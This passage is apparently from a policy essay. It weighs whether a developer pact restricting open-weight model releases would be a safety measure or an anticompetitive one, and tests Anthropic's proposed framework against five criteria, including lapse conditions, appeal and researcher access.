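1. Who sets the line. Closed developers that wanted protection would place it just below their rivals' next model. Outsiders who used a published test would sometimes place it where it hurt the closed developers too.
2. Whether it also limits what members sell. Hosting a model can be safe when publishing it is not, so a pact may treat the two differently. But hosted models can also be dangerous, and if the pact never stops a member from selling anything, only the open-weight developers are giving something up.
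3. Whether it lapses as defences improve. Once software companies have repaired the flaws that a model could exploit, or an outsider has published an equally capable model, the safety reason weakens. The commercial reason remains, and members seeking protection would want the restriction to continue.
4. Whether outsiders can join and appeal. A new developer should be able to join on the same terms as the founders and challenge a ruling before someone who does not compete with it.
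5. Whether researchers keep access. If academics cannot examine withheld models, nobody outside the pact can check that the line is in the right place. Members worried about misuse could offer controlled access, whereas members worried about competition would prefer that nobody looked.

No single result would settle the question, since an honest group might forget to set an end date and a cynical one might invite a few professors to join. Members' conduct below the capability threshold would also be useful evidence. If closed developers regularly published models that passed the test, as they would under the Manhattan Institute's trade, it would be harder to accuse them of wanting to eliminate open models.

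### Testing Anthropic's framework

Nobody has published a draft pact on weights. The nearest detailed text from a closed developer is Anthropic's June framework, which proposes a law. The law would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and exceed the revenue or research spending limits described earlier. The table applies the five signs to the framework twice, first as the law Anthropic proposed and then as a contract in which rival developers adopted the same duties and counted publishing weights as deployment.

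| Sign | What Anthropic proposed | As a law | As a private contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the line | An agency reviews who is covered at least once a year, and outside evaluators assess the risk | Mostly passes | Fails unless an independent body replaces the agency |
| Limits on members' sales | Fines, and bans on deploying further models, for hosted models too | Passes | Passes only if the parties keep these penalties |
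| Lapse | Yearly review, but no end date and no link to better defences | Fails | Fails |
| Joining and appeal | Equal standards for equally capable models, and fast court review | Passes for developers | Fails unless the parties add outside judges |
| Researchers' access | Evaluators can use the strongest models and publish their concerns | Partly passes | Partly passes |

As a law, the framework fares better against this charge than Sacks's description suggests. The fixed-cost complaint is weak because a developer earning $20 million would be covered only if it also spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue. The penalties would also apply to Anthropic's own products, which would be unnecessary if the framework were designed only to remove open models.

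The independence of the evaluators is less certain. Each developer would at first hire its own, though Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Sacks claims that METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff. The framework would require evaluators to disclose their share ownership and funding, so an agency could check such a claim. Thezvi, who supports much of Amodei's plan, doubts that audits will have enough force unless someone specifies what happens when a model fails.

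One penalty would fall much harder on open-weight developers. If a model on the market poses a significant catastrophic risk, the agency could seek to stop its developer from deploying more large models until the developer fixes the problem. A company that hosts its model might do this within days by adding a filter or switching the model off, but a company that has published the weights cannot fix every copy, so on a literal reading its ban might never end. The proposed court review could soften this, but a fair rule would set out in advance what a publisher has to do to have the ban lifted.

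The missing end condition is the clearest failure. Anthropic expects the scope to change, but the one change it describes would cover more models, since it notes that dangerous ones may become cheaper to train. The framework's second part recommends spending on defences against biological and cyber attacks but does not relax developers' duties as those defences improve. Amodei's November outline goes somewhat further by tying the pace of development to progress in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Those safeguards are mainly protections around the model, however, and a rule on weights would also need to consider how well hospitals, banks and software companies could withstand misuse of the model.

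The renewable one-year promise suggested earlier would be a fairly simple fix for a pact on weights. Each restriction would expire unless an independent body found that the model was still dangerous to publish, given current defences and whatever outsiders had already released. The members would have to justify each renewal, and open-weight developers and their customers would have a regular chance to object. In the meantime, researchers could test the withheld model on the developer's computers, including after hostile fine-tuning, and publish any evidence that the restriction was no longer needed.
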